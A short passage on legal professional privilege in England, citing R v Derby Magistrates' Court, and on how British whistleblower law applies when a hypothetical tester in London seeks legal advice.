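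Privilege is particularly strong in England. In *R v Derby Magistrates' Court* (1995), the House of Lords refused to order the disclosure of what a former murder suspect had told his solicitors, even though it might have helped another man defend himself against the same charge. As in the United States, privilege doesn't cover conversations meant to further a crime or fraud.

The tester in London could safely ask a lawyer for advice, because British whistleblower law protects a qualifying disclosure, without further conditions, if it is made while getting legal advice. The lawyer, however, could not claim whistleblower protection for revealing privileged information that the tester shared in that conversation.
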